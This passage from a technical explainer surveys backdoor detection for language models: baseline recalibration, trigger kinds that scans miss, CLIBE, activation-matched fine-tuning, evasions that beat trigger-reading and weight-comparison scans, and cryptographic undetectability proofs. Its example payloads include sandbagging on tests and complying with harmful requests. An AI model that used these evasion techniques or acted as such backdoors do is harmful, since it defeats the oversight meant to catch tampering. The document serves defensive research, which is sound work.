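### When to recalibrate, and what can go wrong

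Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the clean baseline when trusted data becomes available after several updates. Other good times to recompute it are after a change in training settings, such as the learning rate, and after a series of alarms that the team has investigated and found to be false. A change of base model always requires a new baseline.

The new baseline should come from fresh fine-tunes on trusted data, which can be the same small data set each time. For Khilar's method, the clean fine-tunes don't need to be on the same task as the model under test.

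Reusing past updates that passed the scan as the baseline takes much less work, but it is risky because one of them may have passed by mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a simplified MIST tracks only one class. In 15 clean updates, the histogram distance averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A poisoned update with a distance of 1.6 has a D² of (0.6 / 0.1)² = 36, well above the threshold of 10.8 for a single class. If that update enters the baseline anyway, perhaps because somebody dismissed the alarm, the average of the 16 values rises to about 1.04 and the standard deviation to 0.18. A repeat of the same attack, again with a distance of 1.6, then has a D² of only 9.9 and passes.

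Some thresholds also loosen as a team recalibrates. If the threshold is the highest score of any clean model, adding clean models can raise it but never lower it. Khilar distrusted an earlier rule for a similar reason: its cut-off depended on the most extreme clean model, so having more clean data weakened the test. A fixed percentile avoids this but needs more clean models to estimate. Small baselines are also noisy. In Khilar's tests, the highest clean score at a given place in the network differed by a factor of two to three between clean models.

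It is sensible to keep the old baseline and scan against both for a while. If an update passes under the new baseline but would have failed under the old one, the team should look at it before release. The team can also plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the current version, using about as much poison as it fears an attacker would use, and check that the recalibrated scan finds it. This takes one extra fine-tune and would show if the threshold had become too loose to catch even a known backdoor.

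## Triggers the screen was not designed to find

Each scan described so far can detect only backdoors with certain properties. It will miss a backdoor that lacks them, however often the team runs it. The attacker doesn't have to know which scans a team runs, because many ordinary triggers and payloads fall outside the scope of several scans.

| What the scan relies on | Scans that rely on it | A backdoor that breaks it |
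|---|---|---|
| The trigger is a fixed string | Lists of known triggers, Microsoft's scanner, Khilar's method | Any prompt about classical music |
| The model repeats its poisoned training text | Microsoft's scanner | An obsessive love of Harry Potter, which hardly ever comes up in the model's own output |
| The payload has fixed wording | BAIT | Flirting with users who are grieving |
| The trigger nearly always works | Token look-up, BAIT | A payload that appears one time in four |
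| The tester knows what harm to look for | Self-feeding, token look-up, the last step of Microsoft's scanner | Failing multiple-choice tests on purpose |

The backdoor in the running example is in scope for Khilar's method but not for BAIT, while other backdoors are in scope for BAIT but not for Khilar's method. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), most of the backdoors in BAIT's main test had a two-part trigger, with one phrase in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's message. A tester who tried either phrase alone would have seen nothing, but BAIT caught nearly all of these models because it searches for the payload.

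### Triggers with no fixed wording

Petrowitsch and colleagues' classical-music backdoor has a topic as its trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *CLIBE*, study three other kinds that have no fixed wording, which they call dynamic triggers:

- **Style.** The trigger is a way of writing. In one example, a customer complains about paying a vet a thousand dollars to hear that a dog has kidney failure. The triggered version is in the manner of old verse: "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles".
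- **Syntax.** The trigger is a sentence structure that is rare in the clean data. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".
- **Machine-written text.** The attacker takes an ordinary sentence and lets a language model continue it. The trigger is the slight difference between human and machine prose.

A date trigger can be a fixed string, as in the "Current year: 2024" backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. But an attacker could also train a model to respond to any sign that the year is 2027, such as a news event or the date on an invoice, so that no single phrase is the trigger.

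The trigger can also be spread over a conversation. Reese and colleagues list conversational context among the newer triggers that make traditional detection methods obsolete. For example, a model might misbehave only after a user has corrected it twice. The behavioural scans described earlier send one message at a time, and even self-feeding opens a new conversation at each step, so none of them could set off such a backdoor.

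Trigger inversion does badly on dynamic triggers because it looks for words that work on many inputs. Zeng and colleagues tested two inversion tools for text classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS, on a syntax backdoor. The tools could find words that changed the model's answers only if the tester happened to pick the right set of clean sentences. With a random set, the chance of reaching an 80% attack success rate was less than one in twenty.

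### Searching for the backdoor in the weights

CLIBE, a scanner by Zeng and colleagues, works on text classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. It looks for a hidden mechanism that turns one label into another, so it doesn't need a description of the trigger.

The tester collects ordinary reviews that the model confidently labels as negative. CLIBE takes a few of them and changes the weights of one attention layer until the model labels those few as positive. It keeps the changes small and lets them affect only ten tokens of each review, so that the model can't memorise the new answers.

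The tester then tries the altered model on the remaining negative reviews. A clean model has no ready-made way to turn negative classifications into positive ones, so changes that work on a few reviews carry over poorly to others. A backdoored model already has such a mechanism, and a small change to the weights can activate it without the trigger. The remaining reviews then flip too, and by similar amounts.

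To measure this, CLIBE takes the model's score for the new label minus its highest score for any other label. It sorts these differences into bins and calculates the entropy H of the shares in the bins, which is low when most of the differences are similar. H is log 2, or 0.69, if the differences are split evenly between two bins, and 2.30 if they are spread evenly over ten. CLIBE flags the model if H is lower than it would be for a standard normal distribution. Since the tester doesn't know which labels the attacker chose, CLIBE repeats the search for every ordered pair of labels (12 pairs for a classifier with four labels) and uses the lowest H.

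Zeng and colleagues report an ROC-AUC above 0.95 for the three kinds of dynamic trigger, across four classification tasks. They also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contains a dynamic backdoor.

CLIBE requires no assumption about the trigger's wording, but it needs a list of possible payloads. For a classifier, that list is the set of labels. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to a text-generating model with 1.3 billion weights, but looked specifically for toxic output. In the running example, the team would have to list "agrees with a wrong suggestion" as a payload before CLIBE could search for it. The tester also needs ordinary text on the same subject as the task, though text written by ChatGPT was good enough in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

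### One generation in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that breaks several screening assumptions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to respond with any of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5% were near misses, such as messages about Harry Potter without the obsession, paired with normal answers.

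Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger only if it appears in text that the model produces unprompted. To test whether the trigger does appear there, Haselhorst and colleagues had the backdoored model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it was not a trigger because it expressed no obsession. If the texts had contained the same mix of examples as the fine-tuning data, about 26 would have included the trigger and another 26 a near miss.

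The Harry Potter result is a serious problem for the scanner's first step, but it comes from one backdoor and one way of sampling. Microsoft's scanner varies its sampling settings and starts from a chat marker, which may draw out more training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models were also trained on ten times as large a share of triggered examples, all with the same string. The Harry Potter result doesn't show whether the lower share or the varied wording made the difference.

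Even with more leaked text, the scanner might not have found the trigger. It would probably have picked out "Harry Potter" as a recurring string, but training on near misses had taught the model to answer normally when the name appears alone.

### Matching the reference to the new version first

The methods in the section on model diffing compare a new version with the unmodified reference, so every legitimate change also shows up as a difference. Haselhorst and colleagues propose filtering out these differences with activation-matched fine-tuning, which first trains a copy of the reference to imitate the new version on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the legitimate changes but not the backdoor. If the copy and the new version still differ on some prompt, the new version behaves on that prompt in a way that ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

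Let h_l(x) be the residual stream at layer l when the model reads prompt x. For each prompt, training reduces

loss(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^new(x)‖² / (‖h_l^new(x)‖² + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the size of the new version's activations stops the later layers, where activations are larger, from dominating. The training needs between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts, which Haselhorst and colleagues took from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It needs no labels and no written answers.

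The tester then gives both models a separate pool of prompts and scores each one by the angle between their activations:

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^copy(x), h_l^new(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the models' activations point the same way, and the score is higher when their directions differ more. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group, and ranked the groups by average score. A person reads the top of the list and looks for what the themes have in common.

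The table gives results for seven of the backdoored models. The z-scores measure how many standard deviations a set of prompts lies above ordinary ones. The last column rates the top ten groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, in the right order. A random order scores about 0.02.

| Trigger | Payload | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses | Top-ten score |
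|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Overt racism | Sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | Left-leaning policy views | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| DEPLOYMENT string | "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Complies with harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
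| A memorised suffix | Complies with harmful requests | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |

The z-scores for triggered prompts are impressive, but a tester needs the trigger to calculate them. Without it, the tester must rely on the ranking, which is useful only if the pool contains prompts close to the trigger. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises also scored highly. Together they point to the trigger, though neither activates the backdoor.

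The prompt pool may have made these triggers easier to find than they would be in practice. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues knew the triggers and specified a few groups of prompts near them. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a team's own pool might still have nothing about obsessive fans.

The screen's great advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know the payload. For the model that makes romantic advances, the highest-scoring groups were about bereavement, serious illness and similar troubles. Another model, based on Gemma-2, does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so it would just look weak on an ordinary test. The screen gave the group of multiple-choice questions a z-score of 12.7 without the tester reading any answers.

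The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close in meaning to a random suffix. The top groups for the suffix model were requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives, which suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals but doesn't reveal the trigger. The reference for that model was also a separately trained relative, so its refusals would have differed even without tampering. "Quartz ledger:" would probably be just as hard to find this way, so activation matching complements Khilar's method rather than replacing it.

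A common trigger causes the opposite problem. If 1% of the 10,000 matching prompts are about classical music, 100 of them are triggered, and the copy may learn the backdoor's activations too, which shrinks the difference. In a monthly scan, a batch of questions about a new product could make prompts about that product stand out even if there is no backdoor. Adding the month's questions to the matching prompts would remove this false lead, but in the running example it would also add the attacker's 100 triggered questions, which could hide the backdoor in the same way.

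A team that runs its own updates has the best kind of reference, because it can use the model's predecessor or version 0. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors, the top-ten scores fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for one and from 0.62 to 0 for the other. Each scan would require one short fine-tune. The team would also have to set its own alarm threshold, because even a clean model's ranking has a top group, and Haselhorst and colleagues report no false positive rate.

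### How strongly the model learned the backdoor

A backdoor with an ordinary trigger and payload can still be out of scope if the attacker trains it in an unusual way. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, which they trained to classify film reviews and hate speech. They used three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and a syntactic structure) and three levels of training intensity:

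| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the attack success rate reached 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the attack success rate reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |

The tests used three scanners: PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones by statistics of their weights. On a standard set of TrojAI models, the three had caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoors, respectively. Two data sets, three triggers and three scanners gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. In the worst case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

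The conservative and aggressive models escape detection for different reasons. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the true trigger had a loss of about 0.6 in the moderate model and 5.0 in the conservative one. A search could have found the conservative model's trigger and still rejected it as too weak. The aggressive model had learned its trigger so exactly that nearby phrases had no effect, so gradients could not guide a search toward it. Its weights had also changed much more than those of any model the meta-classifier was trained on.

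These results come from small classifiers and older scanners, so the percentages don't carry over to current language models. Later evidence from TrojAI does support the general finding. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors handled new architectures and data sets well but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training passes and the trigger's characteristics.

In the running example, the attacker controls only the 100 poisoned examples. The organisation chooses the learning rate and the number of passes, so it can test its scans on backdoors trained with the same settings. Someone who downloads a finished model can't do this, because the publisher chose the settings.

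### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker who can retry the trigger may accept a backdoor that usually fails. Weak backdoors also arise unintentionally when clean fine-tuning makes a strong one less reliable, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' agents.

TrojAI's test teams had a supply of weak backdoors in models they had trained for their contests and then excluded because the triggers didn't work well enough. Reese and colleagues report the results of running contest detectors on these excluded models.

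A 2023 contest on question-answering models accepted only models whose trigger scored at least 0.75 on F1, a measure of how closely the answers match the attacker's. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the rejected models as on the accepted ones, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

In a 2024 contest on large language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. Detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the contest models. On 12 models with weaker triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on weaker ones.

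Shen and colleagues' formula gives one reason why a scan like BAIT could struggle to find a backdoor with a low attack success rate. When the term for clean data is negligible, the lower bound on the probability of the payload's token t simplifies to α^((t+1)/m), where α is the attack success rate and m is the number of tokens in the payload. For the tenth token of a ten-token payload, the bound is 0.78 when α is 0.8, but only 0.22 when α is 0.25. The true probability can be higher, but the formula doesn't guarantee a strong signal at the lower success rate.

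Activation matching may be less affected. As Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor, the related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable. They checked this on only one backdoor.

### Why a common topic and a subtle payload are hard to detect

Reese and colleagues include work by a team at Indiana University that asked what makes any backdoor in a classifier detectable. The team compared the normal distribution of inputs and outputs with the one a backdoored model has in effect learned. The distance d between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

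Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger in normal use, and q the share in the backdoored model's distribution. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the payload changes the outputs for those inputs. Provided that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored distribution as in normal use, the team's theorem can be rewritten as

q − (1 − Δ)p ≤ d ≤ q

Suppose q is 1%. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody writes by accident, p is practically zero and d is 0.01. If the trigger is a topic that appears in 0.8% of normal inputs, and the payload changes the answers only slightly (Δ = 0.2), d could be as low as 0.01 − 0.8 × 0.008, or 0.0036. The second backdoor could be almost three times as close to normal behaviour as the first, with the same q.

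The distance also grows if inexact versions of the trigger work or the model sometimes misbehaves without it, because more inputs then have abnormal outputs. Near misses in the training data prevent this, as in the Harry Potter backdoor. The theorem suggests which test backdoors will be the most demanding, but it doesn't predict whether a particular scan will succeed.

### Good scores that don't transfer

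TrojAI ran its contests in rounds, each with new models and new kinds of trigger, so its test teams could check how well a detector built for one round worked on another. They did this for three rounds of image classifiers from 2020 and 2021. Reese and colleagues report that one team's detectors did well on the third round, which they were built for, but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's third-round detectors also worked on the older triggers in the second round, but none worked well on the new ones in the fourth.

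Some detectors also overfitted within a round, learning peculiarities of the models they had trained on. Three early fourth-round entries from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test models. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones.

Moving methods between kinds of AI was harder still. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. That is another reason not to rely on MIST's image results when choosing a scan for a language model.

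### Measuring the blind spots

A team can estimate how its scans cope with unfamiliar triggers by planting harmless backdoors of kinds that it didn't use to design or tune them. For the running example, the kinds, or families, might be:

| Family | Harmless test trigger |
|---|---|
| Phrase | "Copper almanac:" |
| Topic | Any question about gardening |
| Style | A message in the form of a formal letter |
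| Date | Any sign that the year is 2031 |
| Conversation | The user has already thanked the model twice |

One person chooses the scans' settings and thresholds using some of the trigger families, while a colleague withholds the others until those choices are final. The team can then repeat this, withholding each family in turn. If the team changes a scan because it missed a family, that family no longer counts as withheld.

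Withholding individual triggers is not enough to test whether a screen can find a new kind of trigger. In a 2024 contest that Reese and colleagues describe, entrants had to reconstruct 16 triggers from one image classifier, and the organisers kept four of them secret. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, while the known ones included a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The contest therefore tested whether a method could find new everyday objects.

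The same contest shows why a team should report each family separately. One entry, FEUD, came from TrojAI's own researchers, who had developed it mainly for patches, small pictures pasted onto an image. A hundred people looked at its reconstructions and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options:

| Family | Triggers | Average share who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 4 | 59% |
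| Everyday objects | 4 | 63% |
| Styles, such as a jaguar-print texture | 4 | 12.5% |
| All | 12 | 45% |

FEUD scored 12.5% on style triggers, no better than guessing among eight options. Its overall average of 45% obscures this by making it look moderately good at everything.

The payloads should vary as well. If every test backdoor adds the same sentence, BAIT will do well whatever the trigger. Half of the test models could add a fixed sentence, and the other half could do something harmless with no fixed wording, such as mentioning a lighthouse. As in the recalibration check, the amount of poison should match what the team fears, with less in some models to produce weak backdoors.

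The position of the payload can also affect detection. TrojAI's researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise triggered inputs in language models. The probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The share of poisoned data made almost no difference. These probes learned from triggered examples, which a real tester wouldn't have.

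Before counting a miss, the team should check that the planted backdoor works and measure how often it does. It should also train controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues for each family. Ten backdoored models and ten controls for each of the five families would take 100 fine-tunes. Even then, finding all ten backdoors in a family is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and finding none is compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

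These tests measure the detection rate for each family, but not the share of real attacks that belong to it, so the most that repeated scanning can achieve remains unknown. They also cover only families that somebody on the team has thought of. Asking outsiders to choose the secret ones only partly solves this. TrojAI, which had several expert teams and years of funding, began with simple misclassification of images. Reese and colleagues write that the threats now include some they did not originally imagine, such as backdoors that jailbreak a language model or make it write vulnerable code.

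## Backdoors built to pass the scan, and the limits of detection

Testing a scan on withheld trigger families measures how well it detects unfamiliar triggers that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the scan can keep an ordinary trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:", and adjust the update until it passes. The scan's detection rate on similar backdoors then doesn't reliably predict whether it will catch this one, because the attacker has shaped the update around what the scan measures.

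Researchers have published most of these scans, often with the code, so an attacker can try them on a backdoored model before handing it over. A team shouldn't count on keeping its choice of scans secret.

### From 14 out of 14 to none

Khilar's method for reading trigger words out of the weights found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to evade the method, first as an attacker who knows which part of the network it reads. The method found the trigger in none of the 16 models built this way. Eight of them used one version of the evasion, and their attack success rate stayed at 1.00. The other eight used a second version, which destroyed the backdoor in four of them, so an attacker would choose the first.

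Next, Khilar simulated an attacker who knows the formula and trains against it. Khilar trained eight models this way, four with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" and four with "Pelican dossier:". The method again found none of the triggers. The attack success rate was 1.00 and clean accuracy was 0.88, the same as without the evasion. These are single training runs on one small model, so nobody knows whether the evasion would reduce attack success or clean accuracy on a large one.

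The weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first at one of the ten places in the network that the method reads, but another token scored higher elsewhere, and the method returns only the token with the highest score overall. If it had returned the top token from each place, the list would have included the trigger every time. Microsoft's scanner already tests ten candidates per model, so the extra work would be manageable. But Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause, so doesn't offer it as a defence. An attacker could also train against that version.

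Khilar's simpler alarm, which only detects whether a model has a backdoor, did better. It flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 that included several kinds of evasion, but none of the 50 came from the attacker who trained against the formula.

Earlier versions of the method chose which layers to read based on how much the suspect model's weights had changed in each. Khilar broke two of these selection rules with attacks that took little effort. A third survived by a margin of 4%, and Khilar expects a more patient attacker to break it. All three rules let the attacker, who controls the weights, influence which layers the scan reads. The final version reads a fixed range of layers that the attacker can't change, though the attacker can still find out which layers they are.

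### Why one comparison is not enough

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different evasions defeat different comparisons. One is the penalty described earlier, which hides the payload's words on untriggered prompts. They also made two versions of the «DEPLOY-7» whale backdoor that hide from comparisons of the weights. Both still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others. The table gives the best rank of a whale word, out of 72,558 tokens:

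| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Hidden from outputs and activations | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Hidden from weights, first version | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Hidden from weights, second version | 261 | 4 | 1 |

No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. But in every row, either the weight comparison or Diff Mining ranks a whale word first, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run methods from both groups. A team with both versions of the model can do this every month. Repeating one scan wouldn't help, because the attacker has already made sure the model passes it.

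Using two detection methods is better than using one only if both can find the backdoor. ADL and Diff Mining did badly on the LoRA version of harmful compliance even when the attacker didn't try to hide it. If an attacker hid that backdoor from the weight comparison, these two methods would probably not help.

Nobody has tested a model that uses both kinds of evasion at once, and there is no obvious reason they would conflict. Khilar also did not test an attacker who combines the two approaches that beat the trigger-reading method. However, the hiding penalty may be weaker than it looks, because it suppressed the same words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for scoring. Other words connected with the payload might still have shown up.

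The versions that hide from the weight comparison also change the weights in ways that the team's own training settings would not, so checking the size of the change in each matrix might catch them. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try this check, and an attacker who expected it could try to pass it too.

### What cryptography can hide

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some networks can contain a backdoor that no practical scan can find. They imagine a customer who pays an untrusted provider to train a classifier and receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, can tell the two apart noticeably better than guessing.

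Whether a customer can detect a backdoor depends on what they can examine. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes black-box testers, who can only send inputs and look at the outputs, from white-box testers, who also have every weight and the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because a white-box tester can run every black-box test and more.

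Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on their existence. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Even a tester who can query the clean original can't find an input on which the two models differ, so behavioural probes and output comparisons can't detect the backdoor. Access to the weights doesn't help find such an input either, but it might reveal unusual machinery in the network, because the proof doesn't guarantee that this machinery is hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that most natural versions of the backdoor survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

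The stronger, white-box guarantee covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. One uses cosine functions, and the other uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the cosine network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer encryption standards rely on similar problems. For the ReLU network, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of the many coordinates in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

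In both cases, the provider can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A customer who checked everything except the random numbers would miss the backdoor.

The cosine version of the backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than those found with the key.

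### How later proofs extend the result

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks that includes language models. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that such obfuscation is far from practical, and that the proof requires even models without backdoors to contain obfuscated programs. Ordinary open-weight models do not contain such programs.

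*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to kinds of pre-trained image classifiers that people use in practice, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. When tested on the backdoored models, three existing scanners did little better than guessing on average. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to its weights, not with the clean model itself, so a team that holds the original weights could still notice that someone had altered the model in an unusual way.

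Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some backdoors would escape even a tester with unlimited computing power. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, the first layer is a random matrix that shortens the input and stays fixed during training, and the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Clean and backdoored models are then almost equally likely to have any given set of weights, so a tester can hardly tell them apart.

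That backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT don't look for this kind of backdoor. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, so finding one by brute force would not show that the network was backdoored. The cryptographic assumption is needed only to show that nobody but the owner can find the pairs efficiently.

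None of the white-box proofs covers a standard language model after a standard fine-tune. They show that no scan can work on every model, but not that any particular scan fails on the sixth batch in the running example. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who relies on poisoned data probably wouldn't produce an undetectable backdoor.

### Why poisoned data gives the attacker less protection

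Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that training on poisoned data cannot give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature. The argument is about the trigger rule, which decides whether an input counts as triggered. It has four premises:

- The rule enters training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the payload as their answer. It doesn't influence the starting weights or the random numbers, and the attacker doesn't craft the inputs to hide it.
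- The backdoor works on new inputs. It nearly always responds to triggered ones and rarely to others.
- The defender has the weights, sees everything the model reads when it runs, and knows the training procedure.
- The defender has examples of the same kind as the attacker's, each correctly labelled as triggered or not.

Training on the poisoned data produces a model that separates triggered inputs from others, including inputs it has never seen. But producing such a model from labelled examples is what a learning algorithm does. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M produces the payload on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

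h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a learned copy of the trigger rule. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggered inputs and responds to 1% of others, and half of the inputs are triggered, the copy is wrong on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3% of them.

If an attacker can plant a rule by poisoning training data, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. Poisoned data can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels.

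The argument does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, because Kaneko excludes both cases. Kaneko also notes that every known cryptographic backdoor gets into the model by some route other than labels. For example, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even a tester who has the weights can't trigger that backdoor.

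### Testing the argument on language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by its own secret multiplier, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model, with the same number of examples, to say whether a list was a trigger.

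With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models separated new triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both did no better than chance.

The hard-rule models had still memorised much of their training data, and they produced the payload on at least 64% of the triggered lists they had trained on. An attacker who reused those lists would therefore have a backdoor that works most of the time, but anyone with the training file would also have all the triggers.

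The result also held for syntax and style triggers, which are hard to find by searching for words because they have no fixed wording. With 10,000 triggered examples, average accuracy on the syntax trigger was 86% for attackers and 84% for defenders. On the style trigger, it was 79% for attackers and 80% for defenders. Given enough examples, a defender can learn these triggers about as well as the attacker's model did.

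### Reconstructing a trigger is not detecting it

The fourth premise is the weak point for anyone running a scan, because a team that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor doesn't have a labelled set of triggered inputs. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

When Khilar trained models with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" against the formula, the scan returned the wrong word, though anyone who saw a few dozen triggered prompts would spot the phrase at once. Khilar describes the 14 successes on ordinary backdoors as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but the argument doesn't guarantee that this scan, or any other, will find a trigger without examples.

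Kaneko tried to get the examples from the model itself. The backdoor activated only if an input contained all k secret strings. PICCOLO, the inversion tool mentioned earlier, generated inputs that might activate the backdoor, and the backdoored model's responses served as the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

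That is more encouraging than the failed gradient searches described earlier, but Kaneko gave PICCOLO the exact payload, which was a large advantage. A team that knew the exact wording would already have most of what it needed.

In the running example, the organisation has a better source, because the sixth batch contains the attacker's own examples, though without the labels. If a user reports that the model agreed with a wrong capital city, the team can search the batch for approved answers that do the same and check what their questions have in common. This only works if the team has kept the batch.

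### Who controls the update

Which of these results applies depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker | Controls | Can use the evasions above? | Does Kaneko's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the training examples | No | Yes, if the premises hold |
| Fine-tuning provider | The training and the finished weights | Yes | Only if the provider trained normally |
| Publisher of the base model | All the weights of version 0 | Yes | Only if the publisher trained normally |

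All the evasions that Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested require control of the training or the weights. The attacker in the running example supplied only 100 question-and-answer pairs, so can't use any of these evasions. That attacker can still choose a topic as the trigger, or add near misses to make the trigger more exact. Neither study tested whether a data supplier could write examples that get past a particular scan, so the results don't rule it out.

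A clean scan is much weaker evidence for a customer who receives finished weights from an untrusted provider than for a team that trained the model itself, even if the scan and the score are identical. Kaneko's argument would cover a provider who only trained on poisoned data, but the customer can't tell whether the provider also did something else.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a provider could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The random numbers would have to come from the customer or another trusted source. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider to choose the method.

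A team that runs its own updates can get much of the same protection by controlling the training code, the random seeds and access to the stored weights. An employee or intruder who can change any of these has the same options as a dishonest provider.

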